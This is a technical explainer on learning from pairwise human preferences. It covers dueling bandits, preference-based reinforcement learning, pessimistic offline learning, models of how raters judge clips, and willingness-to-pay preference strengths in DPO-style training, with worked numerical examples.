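An arm that beats every other arm more than half the time is called the Condorcet winner. If arms have underlying rewards and the link function is increasing, the arm with the highest reward is always the Condorcet winner. Without underlying rewards, there may not be one. Suppose answer A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time:

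| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average against the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | – | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Answer B | 10% | – | 60% | 35% |
| Answer C | 60% | 40% | – | 50% |

Every answer loses to one of the others, so RUCB eventually removes all three from its list of possible champions. When the list is empty, it picks a random answer as champion and the answer that beats it as challenger, so it keeps comparing all three pairs equally often. A learner that always chose A would win 60% of the time against the answers RUCB shows, so RUCB's regret never levels off.

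Cycles can arise even when every rater is consistent. If a third of raters rank the answers A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 67% of the time. But consistent raters can't produce the figures in the table. Each rater's ranking can agree with at most two of the three results, so the three win rates could add up to at most 200%. In the table they add up to 210%, so some raters must be judging different pairs by different standards.

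We can still choose a winner by taking the answer with the highest average win rate, called the Borda winner, which is A here. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair also ranks A first, but it predicts that A beats C 60% of the time, when C actually beats A 60% of the time. Zoghi and colleagues object to the Borda winner because users choosing between it and a Condorcet winner would usually pick the Condorcet winner.

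The Borda winner also depends on which other answers are available. If the developer adds four exact copies of C, A's average falls to 48% and B's rises to 52%. B is now the Borda winner, although it loses to A 90% of the time.

Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, propose a third definition, the von Neumann winner, which is a random mix of arms that wins at least half the time against each arm. For the cycle, suppose the mix plays A, B and C with probabilities $p$, $q$ and $r$. Against A, C's chance of winning is 0.1 above one half and B's is 0.4 below, so the mix breaks even if $0.1r = 0.4q$. Against B, A's chance is 0.4 above one half and C's is 0.1 below, so the mix breaks even if $0.4p = 0.1r$. Both $p$ and $q$ must therefore be a quarter of $r$, which gives $p = q = 1/6$ and $r = 2/3$. This mix also breaks even against C, because the gain from B and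 the loss from A cancel.

The mix includes B, even though A beats it easily, because B is the only answer that beats C. Without B, any mix that included A would lose to C more than half the time, and C on its own would lose to B. Copies of C don't cause a problem, because they split C's two-thirds share of the mix.

A von Neumann winner always exists. Dudík and colleagues treat the comparison as a game between two players who each choose an arm. One player's gain is the other's loss, and both have the same options, so neither has an advantage if both play as well as possible. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, each player therefore has a random strategy, called a von Neumann winner, that at least breaks even on average against any opponent. If there is a Condorcet winner, the von Neumann winner plays that arm every time. Nash learning from human feedback, the training method with the best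 guarantee in the distortion results, is based on the same idea.

Two studies got different results on how often a Condorcet winner exists. Zoghi and colleagues drew random sets from 64 ranking rules, and more than 97% of the sets had a Condorcet winner, whatever their size. Dudík and colleagues used a different collection of 136 rules, with simulated users who were looking for general information, and found that Condorcet winners quickly became rarer as the sets grew. But in over a million of their preference tables, no von Neumann winner used more than five rules, and most used one or three. Both studies simulated clicks, so they can't show how common cycles are among chatbot answers.

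A bandit problem with only comparisons can be reduced to an ordinary bandit problem without assuming that the comparisons come from underlying rewards. *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022) calls that assumption overly restrictive and shows that a simple reduction also works for general comparisons. When there is a Condorcet winner, the resulting regret bounds match or improve on the best earlier ones.

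### One prompt and two answers

A chatbot has to give different answers to different prompts. In a contextual dueling bandit, the learner sees a context, such as a prompt, picks two answers and sees which one wins. Dudík and colleagues treat policies as the competitors. Two policies answer the same random prompt, the rater picks the better answer, and the win rates between policies form a huge table. The von Neumann winner is then a random mix of policies that, on average, at least ties with every other policy.

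To learn it, Dudík and colleagues use another of Ailon and colleagues' reductions, called Sparring. Two ordinary bandit algorithms each choose an answer, and the one whose answer wins gets the higher reward. Because both keep learning, neither faces a stable opponent. Ailon and colleagues couldn't prove a bound for Sparring in their setting, even though it had the lowest regret in all their simulations. Dudík and colleagues could, because they used an algorithm, Exp4.P, that can cope with an environment that changes in any way. With $K$ possible answers and a set $\Pi$ of policies, the regret is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most a constant times

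$$\sqrt{KT\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}$$

Exp4.P has a bound of the same form when it receives rewards, so using comparisons instead again worsens the bound by only a constant factor. Multiplying the number of policies by a thousand adds only about 7 to the logarithm. However, computing time and memory are proportional to the number of policies, so the method is impractical for large sets.

Dudík and colleagues' faster methods first collect comparisons of random pairs, then compute a mix of policies to use from then on. Their regret grows like $T^{2/3}$ instead of $\sqrt{T}$. Ignoring constant factors, regret after a million rounds is 10,000 instead of 1,000. Developers may still prefer this approach, since many systems can't update after every result. RLHF projects that buy labels in batches work in a similar way.

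A language model can write far too many answers for a bound that depends on $K$ to be useful. Theorists therefore often assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, as in the simplest reward models, and that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model. Under these assumptions, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) find in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that comparisons multiply the bounds for ordinary bandits with such rewards by $\sqrt{\kappa}$. Here $\kappa$ is the inverse of the logistic curve's smallest slope over the possible reward gaps.

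This factor doesn't grow with the number of rounds, but it can be large. It is about 3 if the largest gap is 2, about 12 if it is 5, and about 150 if it is 10, because the logistic curve is nearly flat at large gaps. Earlier work that Schlaginhaufen and colleagues cite avoids the factor by assuming a linear link function. The factor therefore comes from the shape of the link function rather than from the use of comparisons.

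*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) describes a case in which comparisons are equivalent to noisy scores. If raters always compare a new answer with the same reference answer, and the link function is linear for small reward gaps, the new answer's chance of winning is its reward plus a constant. The learner then has an ordinary contextual bandit problem with noisy rewards. If some sources of feedback depart from the ideal preferences, their errors distort these rewards directly. The paper proves that a standard algorithm that treats all feedback as equally reliable can then have more regret than necessary.

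Regret is the right measure when users see the comparisons, for example when a chatbot shows them two answers and asks which they prefer. It is less suitable for paid raters, because showing them a bad answer does little harm. Developers who hire raters care mainly about the quality of the final policy. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues analyse this separately, using a version of their algorithm that only explores and so has no reason to compare the best answer with itself.

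## How does reinforcement learning change when people compare whole behaviours?

In a bandit problem, one choice has no effect on the next, but in most behaviour it does. A robot that leans too far forward will fall a moment later, and people judge it by watching the whole movement.

Learning from comparisons is harder when people compare whole behaviours. One label covers many actions, so the learner has to work out which of them mattered. As the policy improves, it reaches situations that no rater has judged. The learner also has separate budgets for simulated steps and human comparisons, because a simulated robot can take millions of steps for a few dollars, while a person can compare perhaps a thousand pairs of short videos in an hour.

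### Working out which step mattered

Christiano and colleagues gave every step its own predicted reward $\hat r$ and added these up over a short video clip. The Bradley–Terry model then compares the two totals:

$$P(\text{clip 1 beats clip 2}) = \sigma\left(\sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t) - \sum_t \hat r(s^2_t,a^2_t)\right)$$

A label raises the reward of every step in the winning clip equally and lowers the reward of every step in the losing clip, so a single label can't show which step mattered. Many labels together can, because they raise the reward of a step as often as they lower it when that step is equally common in winning and losing clips.

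Suppose a family prefers a dinner with browned onions and burned sauce to one with raw onions and burned sauce. The sauce is in both dinners, so the increase and decrease in its estimated reward cancel, and the comparison only raises the reward for browned onions relative to raw ones. But if the cook always serves fresh bread with browned onions and never with raw ones, more comparisons won't show whether the family likes the onions or the bread.

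The unknown zero point also matters more here than for single answers. Suppose each step costs a delivery robot 1 point and delivering the parcel earns 10. If the reward model adds 2 to every step, its predictions of which clip people prefer don't change when the clips are equally long. But each step now earns the robot 1 point, so with unlimited time it does best by never delivering the parcel. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by removing episodes of variable length, although they did so because how an episode ends can reveal the task.

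Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculate how many trajectories a learner needs when each has only one label. In their setting, each of $H$ steps has a hidden reward between 0 and 1, and the learner sees only a noisy total. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy, it needs a number of trajectories proportional to $H^4/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Doubling the number of steps therefore requires 16 times as many trajectories for the same error, or four times as many if the allowed error also doubles. They prove that no method can improve on this growth in general, even when there are only two actions and their results are fully predictable. They attribute one factor of $H$ to the missing rewards for individual steps.

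When comparisons between trajectories replace total scores, the guarantee grows with $H$ in the same way, up to constants that depend on the preference model. If those constants are small, most of the extra difficulty comes from judging whole behaviours, and little from comparing them instead of scoring them.

Some tasks are much harder to learn. If a recipe has 20 steps and any mistake ruins the dinner, nearly every dinner fails, and the learner can tell almost nothing from a failed dinner about which steps went wrong. Ren and Xie prove that for tasks like this, a learner with a fixed dataset may need on the order of $2^H$ trajectories, which is about a million for 20 steps, even if it sees a score for each trajectory.

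Similarly, a learner that can try things out can learn efficiently from totals in some problems but not in others. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) give an algorithm whose data needs grow only as $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ times a measure of how varied the reachable situations are, and they extend it to comparisons. They also construct a two-step problem in which learning from totals takes exponentially more data than learning from a reward at each step, where the exponent is the number of features the reward depends on.

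Chen, Jia and colleagues' algorithm fits the rewards and the long-term values of actions together. They show that fitting a reward model first and then exploring with it can leave the learner stuck in regions where it never collects the data that would correct the model. Most RLHF systems fit the reward model separately, but getting stuck is a worst case, and Christiano and colleagues' experiments suggest that this simpler approach often works if new labels keep coming.

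### Robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues ran three processes at the same time. The policy acted and learned from the predicted rewards, raters compared clips of its recent behaviour, and the reward model trained on their answers. Most raters were contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of each task. The clips lasted one to two seconds, and raters typically took three to five seconds to compare two of them.

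On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons per task were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Labels from people generally ranged from half as useful as error-free labels computed from the true reward to equally useful. On the task with a four-legged robot called Ant, though, people's labels were clearly better. The instructions told raters to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which proved to be a helpful intermediate goal.

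Seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons each. The program improved substantially on most of them and matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some. Training on human labels often worked about as well as training on 40% fewer error-free labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest that human labels may have been less effective because of rater errors, disagreements between contractors and uneven labelling speed. On Q\*bert, the program trained on human labels never passed the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Each task had only one training run, so some of the differences between tasks could be due to chance.

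In an Atari run, the program took 50 million steps. People compared 5,500 pairs of clips, with 25 steps in each clip, so they saw at most 275,000 steps, or about 0.6% of the program's behaviour. Five hours of labelling at the US minimum wage would have cost about $36, and the computing about $25. Christiano and colleagues concluded that reducing the number of labels further would save little. It would save much more if raters needed half an hour to compare two long reports, because each label would cost more.

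People could also teach behaviours that had no written reward. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

Longer clips were more useful per clip but less useful per frame. Comparing single frames took people nearly as long as comparing short clips and gave the reward model much less information. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose the shortest clips at which judging time began to rise in proportion to length.

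### Comparisons against perfect scores

To compare preferences with scores, Christiano and colleagues also trained the reward model to predict each clip's true total reward, using squared error, instead of learning from comparisons. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks. On the Atari games, the two methods often gave quite different results, but neither was consistently better.

None of these labels contained errors, so rater noise can't explain the result. Christiano and colleagues think it happened because the size of the rewards varied a lot in the robot tasks. Suppose a few clips are worth about 100 and most are worth 1 or 2. If the reward model's estimate for a clip worth 100 is off by 10%, that adds 100 to the squared error, while swapping the values of clips worth 1 and 2 adds only 2. Training on scores therefore mostly reduces the errors on the few large values. In a comparison,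 getting the order of 1 and 2 wrong matters as much as any other mistake.

In the Atari games, the researchers cut off the rewards at −1 and 1, so the model in effect only had to predict the sign. This removed the problem of scale, so comparisons no longer had a consistent advantage over scores. They couldn't do the same for the robots, because the relative size of the rewards matters there.

The robot result therefore supports comparisons for a different reason than the usual one, which is noise in human judgments. This argument is also narrower, because it depends on how the reward model uses the scores. A developer might get much of the same benefit by rescaling scores or using a loss that is less sensitive to large values, but the experiment included neither. The problem should be small on a rating scale from 1 to 10, since no score can be more than ten times another.

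### When all the labels come from early training

Another experiment used only comparisons gathered at the start of training, and the results were poor. On Pong, a table-tennis game, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves.

Early in training, a policy playing Pong mostly misses the ball, so the first clips teach the reward model that missing is bad but contain few examples of good attacking play. Once the policy has learned to return every ball, it reaches situations that the raters never saw. The reward model's predictions there are guesses, and the policy learns to maximise them. More labels for the early clips wouldn't help, because they would only make the predictions about missing the ball more certain.

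Christiano and colleagues avoided this by spreading the labels over the whole run. For the robots, they collected a quarter of the comparisons before training began and the rest at a gradually falling rate. For Atari, they trained the reward model only on the most recent 3,000 labels, so that old labels from a weaker policy didn't outweigh the new ones.

The same loop is still in use. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a simulated robot arm attempts a task, an AI model that can interpret images judges the attempts, and training alternates between updating the reward model and the policy. Each round allows a fixed number of comparisons. The version for language models in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* draws two answers from the current policy for each new prompt, adds the resulting preference to all the earlier ones, and refits the reward. The refit also favors reward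 functions under which some policy could do very well. This optimism leads the policy to try answers whose reward is uncertain, and the next labels correct the estimated reward if it was too high.

### Asking people only when the reward is uncertain

It would be convenient if developers could use any existing reinforcement-learning algorithm and have something else turn comparisons into rewards. Wang and colleagues designed such an interface in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, the paper that also contains the lemmas about rewards that comparisons can't identify. The learning algorithm sends a trajectory $\tau$ to the interface and gets a number back, as if the environment had supplied a reward. The interface works as follows:

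1. Before training, it runs a random policy once to get a reference trajectory $\tau_0$. It also starts with a list of all the reward functions that the developer considers possible.
2. When the algorithm asks about a trajectory, the interface checks whether it has labelled that trajectory before. If so, it returns the same number.
3. Otherwise, it calculates how much better $\tau$ is than $\tau_0$ under every reward function still on the list. If they all nearly agree, it returns one of their answers without asking anybody.
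4. If they disagree, raters compare $\tau$ with $\tau_0$ many times. The interface turns the share of wins into a reward gap by running the link function backwards.
5. It removes the reward functions that fit the measured gaps badly, and returns the new gap to the algorithm.

The algorithm needs exactly as many trajectories as it would with real rewards, provided that it can tolerate small errors in them. The number of comparisons is at most of the order of

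$$\frac{d^2}{\alpha^2\, g^2}$$

ignoring logarithms. Here $g$ is the largest error in the rewards that the algorithm can tolerate, $\alpha$ is the smallest slope of the link function, and $d$ measures the complexity of the possible reward functions. Roughly, $d$ is the length of the longest series of trajectories in which each one could still come as a surprise. If the reward is a weighted sum of ten features, $d$ is about ten, because once the raters have judged ten sufficiently different trajectories, the interface can calculate the rest. The number of trajectories that the algorithm tries doesn't appear in the formula, so a simulated robot can practise for much longer without creating more work for the raters.

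Simpler approaches each lack one of these advantages. If people compared every trajectory, their workload would grow with the robot's practice time, and training would have to pause for their answers. If the developer learned the complete reward function before training, as in the standard process for language models, they would first have to collect trajectories from every relevant situation. Wang and colleagues argue that, without a good existing dataset, collecting these trajectories is at least as hard as the original learning problem.

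However, the number of comparisons can still be very large even if it doesn't depend on practice time. For small problems with a fixed list of situations and actions, Wang and colleagues combine the interface with a standard algorithm. The bound on the number of episodes is then proportional to $H^3SA$, where $S$ is the number of situations and $A$ the number of actions, while the bound on comparisons is proportional to $H^2S^2A^2/\alpha^2$. With 100 situations, four actions and 20 steps, the bound on comparisons is at least 320 times the bound on episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. These are upper limits, and a real learner may need far fewer comparisons, but they don't show that it would need fewer comparisons than episodes.

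The repeated comparisons in step 4 are also hard to collect in practice because they have to be independent, and one person who compares the same two videos a hundred times will probably give the same answer every time. The developer would need a crowd of raters for each uncertain trajectory. Wang and colleagues also modify a learning algorithm to use single comparisons directly. The number of comparisons then grows more slowly with $d$, but it depends on how complicated the environment is.

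Listing all plausible reward functions isn't possible with a large neural network. As a rough substitute, Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models and asked people about the clips on which the models' predictions differed most. In some tasks this worked worse than choosing clips at random. Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, draw random reward functions from the range that fits the data and ask a person only if these functions disagree enough about a pair of trajectories. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues collect trajectories in batches before choosing which pairs to send to raters, so several raters can work at once.

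The interface requires each trajectory to have an underlying reward. When Wang and colleagues drop this requirement, they look for the von Neumann winner by having two copies of a learning algorithm play against each other. If raters judge only how each trajectory ends, each copy can receive a reward of 1 at the last step for a win and 0 for a loss.

### When one behaviour almost always wins

The slope $\alpha$ in the interface's guarantee can make the number of comparisons enormous, because the link function is nearly flat for lopsided pairs. For the logistic curve, the smallest slope depends on the largest gap in reward:

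| Largest gap | Better trajectory wins | $1/\alpha^2$ | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.1 at that gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 16 | 400 |
| 2 | 88% | 91 | 950 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 22,600 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 485 million | 2.2 million |

The last column grows more slowly than $1/\alpha^2$. The proof has to work for any link function with a minimum slope, and it doesn't use the fact that a win rate near 100% varies less from sample to sample than one near 50%. For the logistic curve, using that fact replaces $1/\alpha^2$ with $1/\alpha$. But $1/\alpha$ equals $2+e^{\Delta}+e^{-\Delta}$, so the number of comparisons still grows exponentially with the gap $\Delta$.

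Large gaps are more likely for whole behaviours than for single actions because small differences add up. If a robot does better by 0.2 in each of 25 steps, the total gap is 5. The interface widens the gaps further by comparing every behaviour with one trajectory from a random policy. As the learned policy improves, it beats that trajectory almost every time, so the raters' answers become less informative.

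*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identifies the same problem in training language models when one of the two answers comes from the starting model. Suppose the best answer is 10 units better than the starting model's. An answer that is only 6 units better beats the starting model's 99.8% of the time, so raters can barely distinguish it from the best one from these comparisons.

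SE-POPO solves this by replacing the opponent during training. The first opponent is the starting model, and after every fixed number of rounds, the improved policy becomes the new opponent. Each new opponent only has to be better than the last by a constant amount, which comparisons can easily show. After about $R$ replacements, where $R$ is the reward range, the opponent is close enough to the best answer for the curve to be steep again. SE-POPO also encourages the policy to explore answers that might have a high chance of winning, instead of answers that might have a high reward.

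With this method, the number of comparisons needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ grows like $R^7/\varepsilon^2$. Chen, Chen and colleagues describe this as the first bound under the Bradley–Terry model that isn't exponential in the range $R$. Its practical value is less clear, because $R^7$ is also large. At a range of 5, $R^7$ is about 78,000, compared with the table's 22,600 for $1/\alpha^2$. $R^7$ is the smaller of the two only when the range exceeds about 6.6. At a range of 10, $R^7$ is 10 million and $1/\alpha^2$ is 485 million. These figures leave out all the other factors in the bounds.

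Chen, Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, using a reward model instead of human raters. On new prompts of the same kind, SE-POPO had a win rate of 73.3%, compared with 72.4% for ordinary DPO repeated in rounds. Its lead was larger on AlpacaEval 2, a public benchmark, where it scored 40.1 against 36.1 after a correction for answer length. In a separate test, three rounds of DPO gave a win rate of 91.2% against the starting model when both answers came from the current policy, and 89.4% when one came from the starting model. This fits the theory, but the difference is small.

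*On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) improves the theory for bandits. In its bound, the part of the regret that dominates in the long run depends on the slope of the curve near the best option rather than on the curve's smallest slope. Good options have similar rewards, so this slope is close to its maximum of 1/4. The algorithm, GINOP, picks two options that both look good but whose difference in reward is still uncertain. Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that learning from comparisons is statistically as efficient as learning from rewards. The exponentially large factor remains in a slower-growing part of the bound, so it can still matter early on.

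Neither result fully covers a robot that acts over many steps. GINOP is for bandits, and Chen, Chen and colleagues treat each answer as a single choice, leaving longer conversations and word-by-word decisions to future work. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues analyse trajectories, but their regret bound also contains the square root of $1/\alpha$. However, their algorithm, like Wu and Sun's, compares a trajectory from the new policy with one from the previous policy. These trajectories are usually much closer in quality than one from a trained policy and one from a random policy, so the comparisons should stay informative regardless of the worst-case bound.

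### Learning from a fixed dataset

Sometimes the developer can't collect new comparisons, perhaps because the money has run out or because trying new behaviours would be dangerous. The early-label experiment on Pong shows how training can go wrong without them. Zhu, Jiao and Jordan showed in 2023 that fitting the most likely rewards to the existing comparisons and training the policy to maximise them can fail. They also showed that using a pessimistic estimate of the rewards can do better.

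Suppose a robot can take one of 51 routes, and raters have compared each with the same reference route. The first route's true reward is 1 higher than the reference's, and 400 comparisons have measured this gap fairly precisely. The other 50 are exactly as good as the reference, and raters have compared each of them only four times. Each has a 1 in 16 chance of winning all four comparisons by luck, so about three of them will probably do so. The best-fitting reward for a route that has never lost is infinite, so the policy chooses one of these lucky routes even though the dataset contains strong evidence that the first route is better.

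This problem gets worse as the number of rare routes grows. Training favors the route with the highest estimated reward, which is often the one whose reward is most overestimated. Averages over the whole dataset can hide this because most comparisons involve the first route, whose estimated reward is nearly right.

A pessimistic learner ranks routes by the lowest reward that is reasonably consistent with the data. For the first route, the one-sided 95% lower limit on the reward is about 0.8. For a route that won four out of four comparisons, the true win rate could be as low as 47%, which corresponds to a reward of about −0.1, so the learner picks the first route. The drift penalty gives a language model some of the same protection by keeping it close to its starting point, but it penalises all changes of the same size equally, however much evidence supports them.

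Ren and Xie's algorithm applies this idea to tasks with many steps. It alternates between two calculations. The first finds rewards and long-term values that fit the data but make the current policy look as bad as possible compared with the behaviour in the dataset. The second changes the policy to do better under those rewards and values. When the data are comparisons, the algorithm uses the logistic loss to measure how well the rewards fit.

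Pessimism can't make up for missing data. The number of trajectories that Ren and Xie's method needs is proportional to a coverage factor, which is the largest ratio of how often the best policy takes an action in a given situation to how often that happens in the data. If the best policy makes a certain turn in half of its runs and the dataset contains that turn in 1% of them, the factor is at least 50. If the turn never occurs in the data, the factor is infinite, and no amount of such data is enough for the guarantee to hold. A developer can rely on a fixed dataset to choose among the behaviours it contains, but not to discover better ones.

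### Do raters judge reward or regret?

All of these methods assume that a rater adds up the rewards in each clip and tends to prefer the larger sum. Knox and colleagues dispute this. They propose that people judge how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. This is the clip's regret, which differs from the regret of a bandit learner because it measures one piece of behaviour instead of a whole learning process. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

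$$V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \left(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right)$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the most reward that anyone could still earn from situation $s$.

Take the delivery robot again, which loses 1 point per step and earns 10 for delivering the parcel. Here are four clips of two steps each:

| Clip | Summed reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| A: starts three steps from the door and walks towards it | −2 | 0 |
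| B: starts three steps from the door and walks away from it | −2 | 4 |
| C: starts one step from the door, wastes a step, then delivers | 8 | 1 |
| D: starts five steps from the door and walks towards it | −2 | 0 |

If raters judge clips by summed reward, they are equally likely to prefer A or B, because neither clip includes the delivery. That seems implausible if they know where the robot is supposed to go. Regret explains a preference for A. Summed reward favours C over D because the robot in C started in a better place, but regret favours D, where the robot made no mistakes.

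If raters judge regret but the developer assumes they judge summed reward, the reward model will learn a higher reward for steps towards the door than for steps away from it, although both really have a reward of −1. The mistake is useful here, because the higher reward guides the robot long before it reaches the door. But if raters prefer D to C, the reward model would also learn that delivering a parcel after a wasted step is worse than walking towards a distant door.

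Christiano and colleagues told raters to choose the clip in which better things happened, to consider only what they saw, and to ignore how the program had got into its situation. These instructions steered raters towards summed reward. Even so, people seem to have looked ahead in the racing game Enduro. They tended to reward any progress towards passing other cars, even though points come only from actually passing them. The program trained on their labels did better than one trained on the true score with a standard algorithm, which rarely passed a car by chance. Rewarding progress in this way fits the regret model better than the summed-reward model, but raters may simply have counted getting closer as good in itself.

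MacGlashan and colleagues' virtual-dog experiment is also consistent with people judging behaviour against an expectation. But their trainers appeared to compare the dog's behaviour with its own earlier behaviour, whereas regret compares it with the best possible behaviour. A rater who doesn't know a game well may not know the best behaviour, and Christiano and colleagues asked contractors to play each Atari game for only five minutes before judging an agent's behaviour in it.

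The dispute matters less for complete trajectories that start in the same situation, such as two finished answers to the same prompt. Both have the same $V^*(s_{\text{start}})$ and no reward left to earn at the end, so the one with the larger summed reward always has the smaller regret. The dispute matters more for unfinished answers, or for replies in the middle of a long conversation, because a rater may also consider what each is likely to lead to.

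## Can raters report how strongly they prefer an answer?

An ordinary comparison between two answers records which one the rater preferred, but not how strongly. Correcting a dangerous medical error therefore counts the same as correcting a spelling mistake. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that this makes comparisons the wrong kind of data for choosing between models. In their example, model A gives a better answer to a medical question, which is worth 100 units, and model B gives better answers to two other questions, worth 0.2 units each. B wins two of the three comparisons, although A is much more useful overall.

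### The impossibility theorem

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method can always find the most preferred model if its only data is which answer won each comparison. In their proof, model 1 gives the better answer to the first of two prompts, and model 2 gives the better answer to the second. Two developers agree on both judgements, but one prefers model 1 because they care more about the first prompt, while the other prefers model 2 because they care more about the second.

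If each developer labels the comparisons, the two datasets are identical. A training method that receives identical data has to treat both developers the same way, so it can't give each of them the right model. More comparisons don't help, because the developers would agree on those too.

The problem arises only when training makes some answers better and others worse, but this seems common. Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 held-out examples while training a model with DPO. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

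### Do win rates already show strength?

The theorem assumes that a person's labels never vary. Real raters are inconsistent, and the Bradley–Terry model already uses how often they prefer one answer over another to estimate how much better it is.

Whitfill and Slocum reply that a win rate can badly misrepresent how much an improvement matters, because correcting a spelling mistake and correcting medical advice both produce an answer that nearly everyone prefers. Collecting more data does not solve this problem.

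They also point out that most pairs in real datasets have only one label, which is too few to estimate a win rate. A reward model partly makes up for this by learning from many similar pairs at once.

### Asking what a better answer is worth

Whitfill and Slocum borrow a method from economics and ask raters for their willingness to pay. The rater picks the better answer and then states the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. A $5 improvement is then worth exactly five $1 improvements, whereas a 5 on a rating scale needn't be five times as good as a 1.

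Five raters, some undergraduates and some experienced freelancers, gave over 25,000 such judgements. They reported that stating an amount made each label take roughly 6–10% longer. One rater preferred a proper explanation of data structures to an answer that was only a spreadsheet error message by 6.34. The value was 0.13 for another pair, in which both answers explained the term "nuclear family".

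To train a reward model on the amounts, Whitfill and Slocum minimise

$$\left(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)-w\right)^2$$

where $w$ is the amount the rater would pay for $y_w$ over $y_l$. Their version of DPO, called CDPO, uses the same loss with DPO's implied rewards. They prove that with accurate amounts for every possible pair, training on them always finds the most preferred model.

The raters didn't actually pay, though. Whitfill and Slocum cite research that found hypothetical and real payments are not very different, but people have little experience buying single chatbot answers. Instead of using money, some raters gave one reference improvement a value of 1 and judged the others against it. In a small set of pairs that several raters judged, they agreed about 67% of the time, which is similar to agreement on ordinary comparisons.

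The researchers also divided each rater's amounts by that rater's standard deviation. This stops raters who name large sums from dominating, but, like standardising scores, it can hide that some people care more than others. Whitfill and Slocum avoid this problem by assuming that only the developer's preferences count.

### Do the amounts contain real information?

Whitfill and Slocum report that the amounts cluster more tightly around the middle than they would if they followed a logistic curve, and they present this as evidence against the Bradley–Terry model. The evidence is weak because the model assumes a logistic curve for raters' errors on a given pair, whereas the spread of amounts across pairs depends mostly on which pairs the developer collects.

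They also found that CDPO predicted the amounts on new pairs with 56% less squared error than DPO. But CDPO would have less error even if the amounts were meaningless and neither model could predict them, because it would learn to predict something close to zero while DPO's predictions would still vary. If DPO's predictions were as spread out as the amounts themselves, its squared error would be twice CDPO's.

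A smaller experiment is more convincing. Raters compared the answers of two models that differed on only three prompts, stated an amount for each pair, and then said which model they preferred overall. The researchers trained a mixture of the two models with DPO and with CDPO, and checked which model got more weight. With so few prompts, DPO in effect picks the model with more wins, and CDPO picks the one with the larger total amount.

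CDPO picked a model that the rater liked at least as much as the other in 90.3% of 401 cases, and DPO did so in 83.3%. The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases. The published percentages imply that the rater was indifferent in 12 of these, and that CDPO was right in 32 of the other 36. So the amounts people gave for single answers help predict their choices between models, although DPO, which only counts wins, was already right most of the time. CDPO's results may be inflated because the same person gave both the amounts and the overall preference, and because the researchers tried several designs in a pilot before expanding the one with promising results.

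### Do they train a better chatbot?

Whitfill and Slocum next trained Mistral-7B, a small language model from 2023, on preference strengths from a simulated rater. CDPO's average reward was 50% higher than DPO's, and CDPO was better after 2,000 training steps than DPO was after more than 14,000. But the simulated rater was a reward model that gave preference strengths without error, and a reward model also graded the results. The experiment therefore shows how useful strengths could be if people reported them perfectly.

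With the real amounts, the gains were much smaller. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, sorted the test pairs into differences of substance and of style:

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Favors the rater's preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, differences of substance only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, differences of style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
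| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

As one would hope, CDPO does better on pairs that raters considered important and worse on style. But both methods are close to the 50% expected from guessing, and on differences of substance both are below it. The results also depend heavily on the drift penalty $\beta$. At 0.01, CDPO favored the preferred answer 65% of the time and DPO 50%, while at 0.25 both did so only 34% of the time. The style figures equal six and five out of nine, so they may come from very few pairs. Whitfill and Slocum give no margins of error for any of these results.

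Part of CDPO's lead may also come from its squared loss. Identity preference optimization uses a squared loss without preference strengths, and it clearly beat DPO on Reddit summaries in the experiments with flipped labels. Training with a squared loss and the same preference strength for every pair would have separated the effect of the loss from the effect of the strengths, but Whitfill and Slocum compared CDPO only with DPO.

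### "Slightly better" and "much better"

Developers who record the strength of a preference usually ask raters to describe it in words instead of putting an amount of money on it, and they don't always use the answers. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that raters for Meta's Llama 3 chose among four grades, from "marginally better" to "significantly better". The developers then treated the top two grades as the same and discarded all other pairs of answers.

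For Llama 2, Meta had used the grades to change the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$-\log\sigma(\Delta-m)$$

As before, $\Delta$ is the winner's reward minus the loser's. The margin $m$ is larger for stronger preferences, and Meta tried values from 0 to 3. With a margin of 3, the loss pushes to widen a reward gap of 3 as strongly as the ordinary loss pushes to widen a gap of 0, so training continues to widen the gap.

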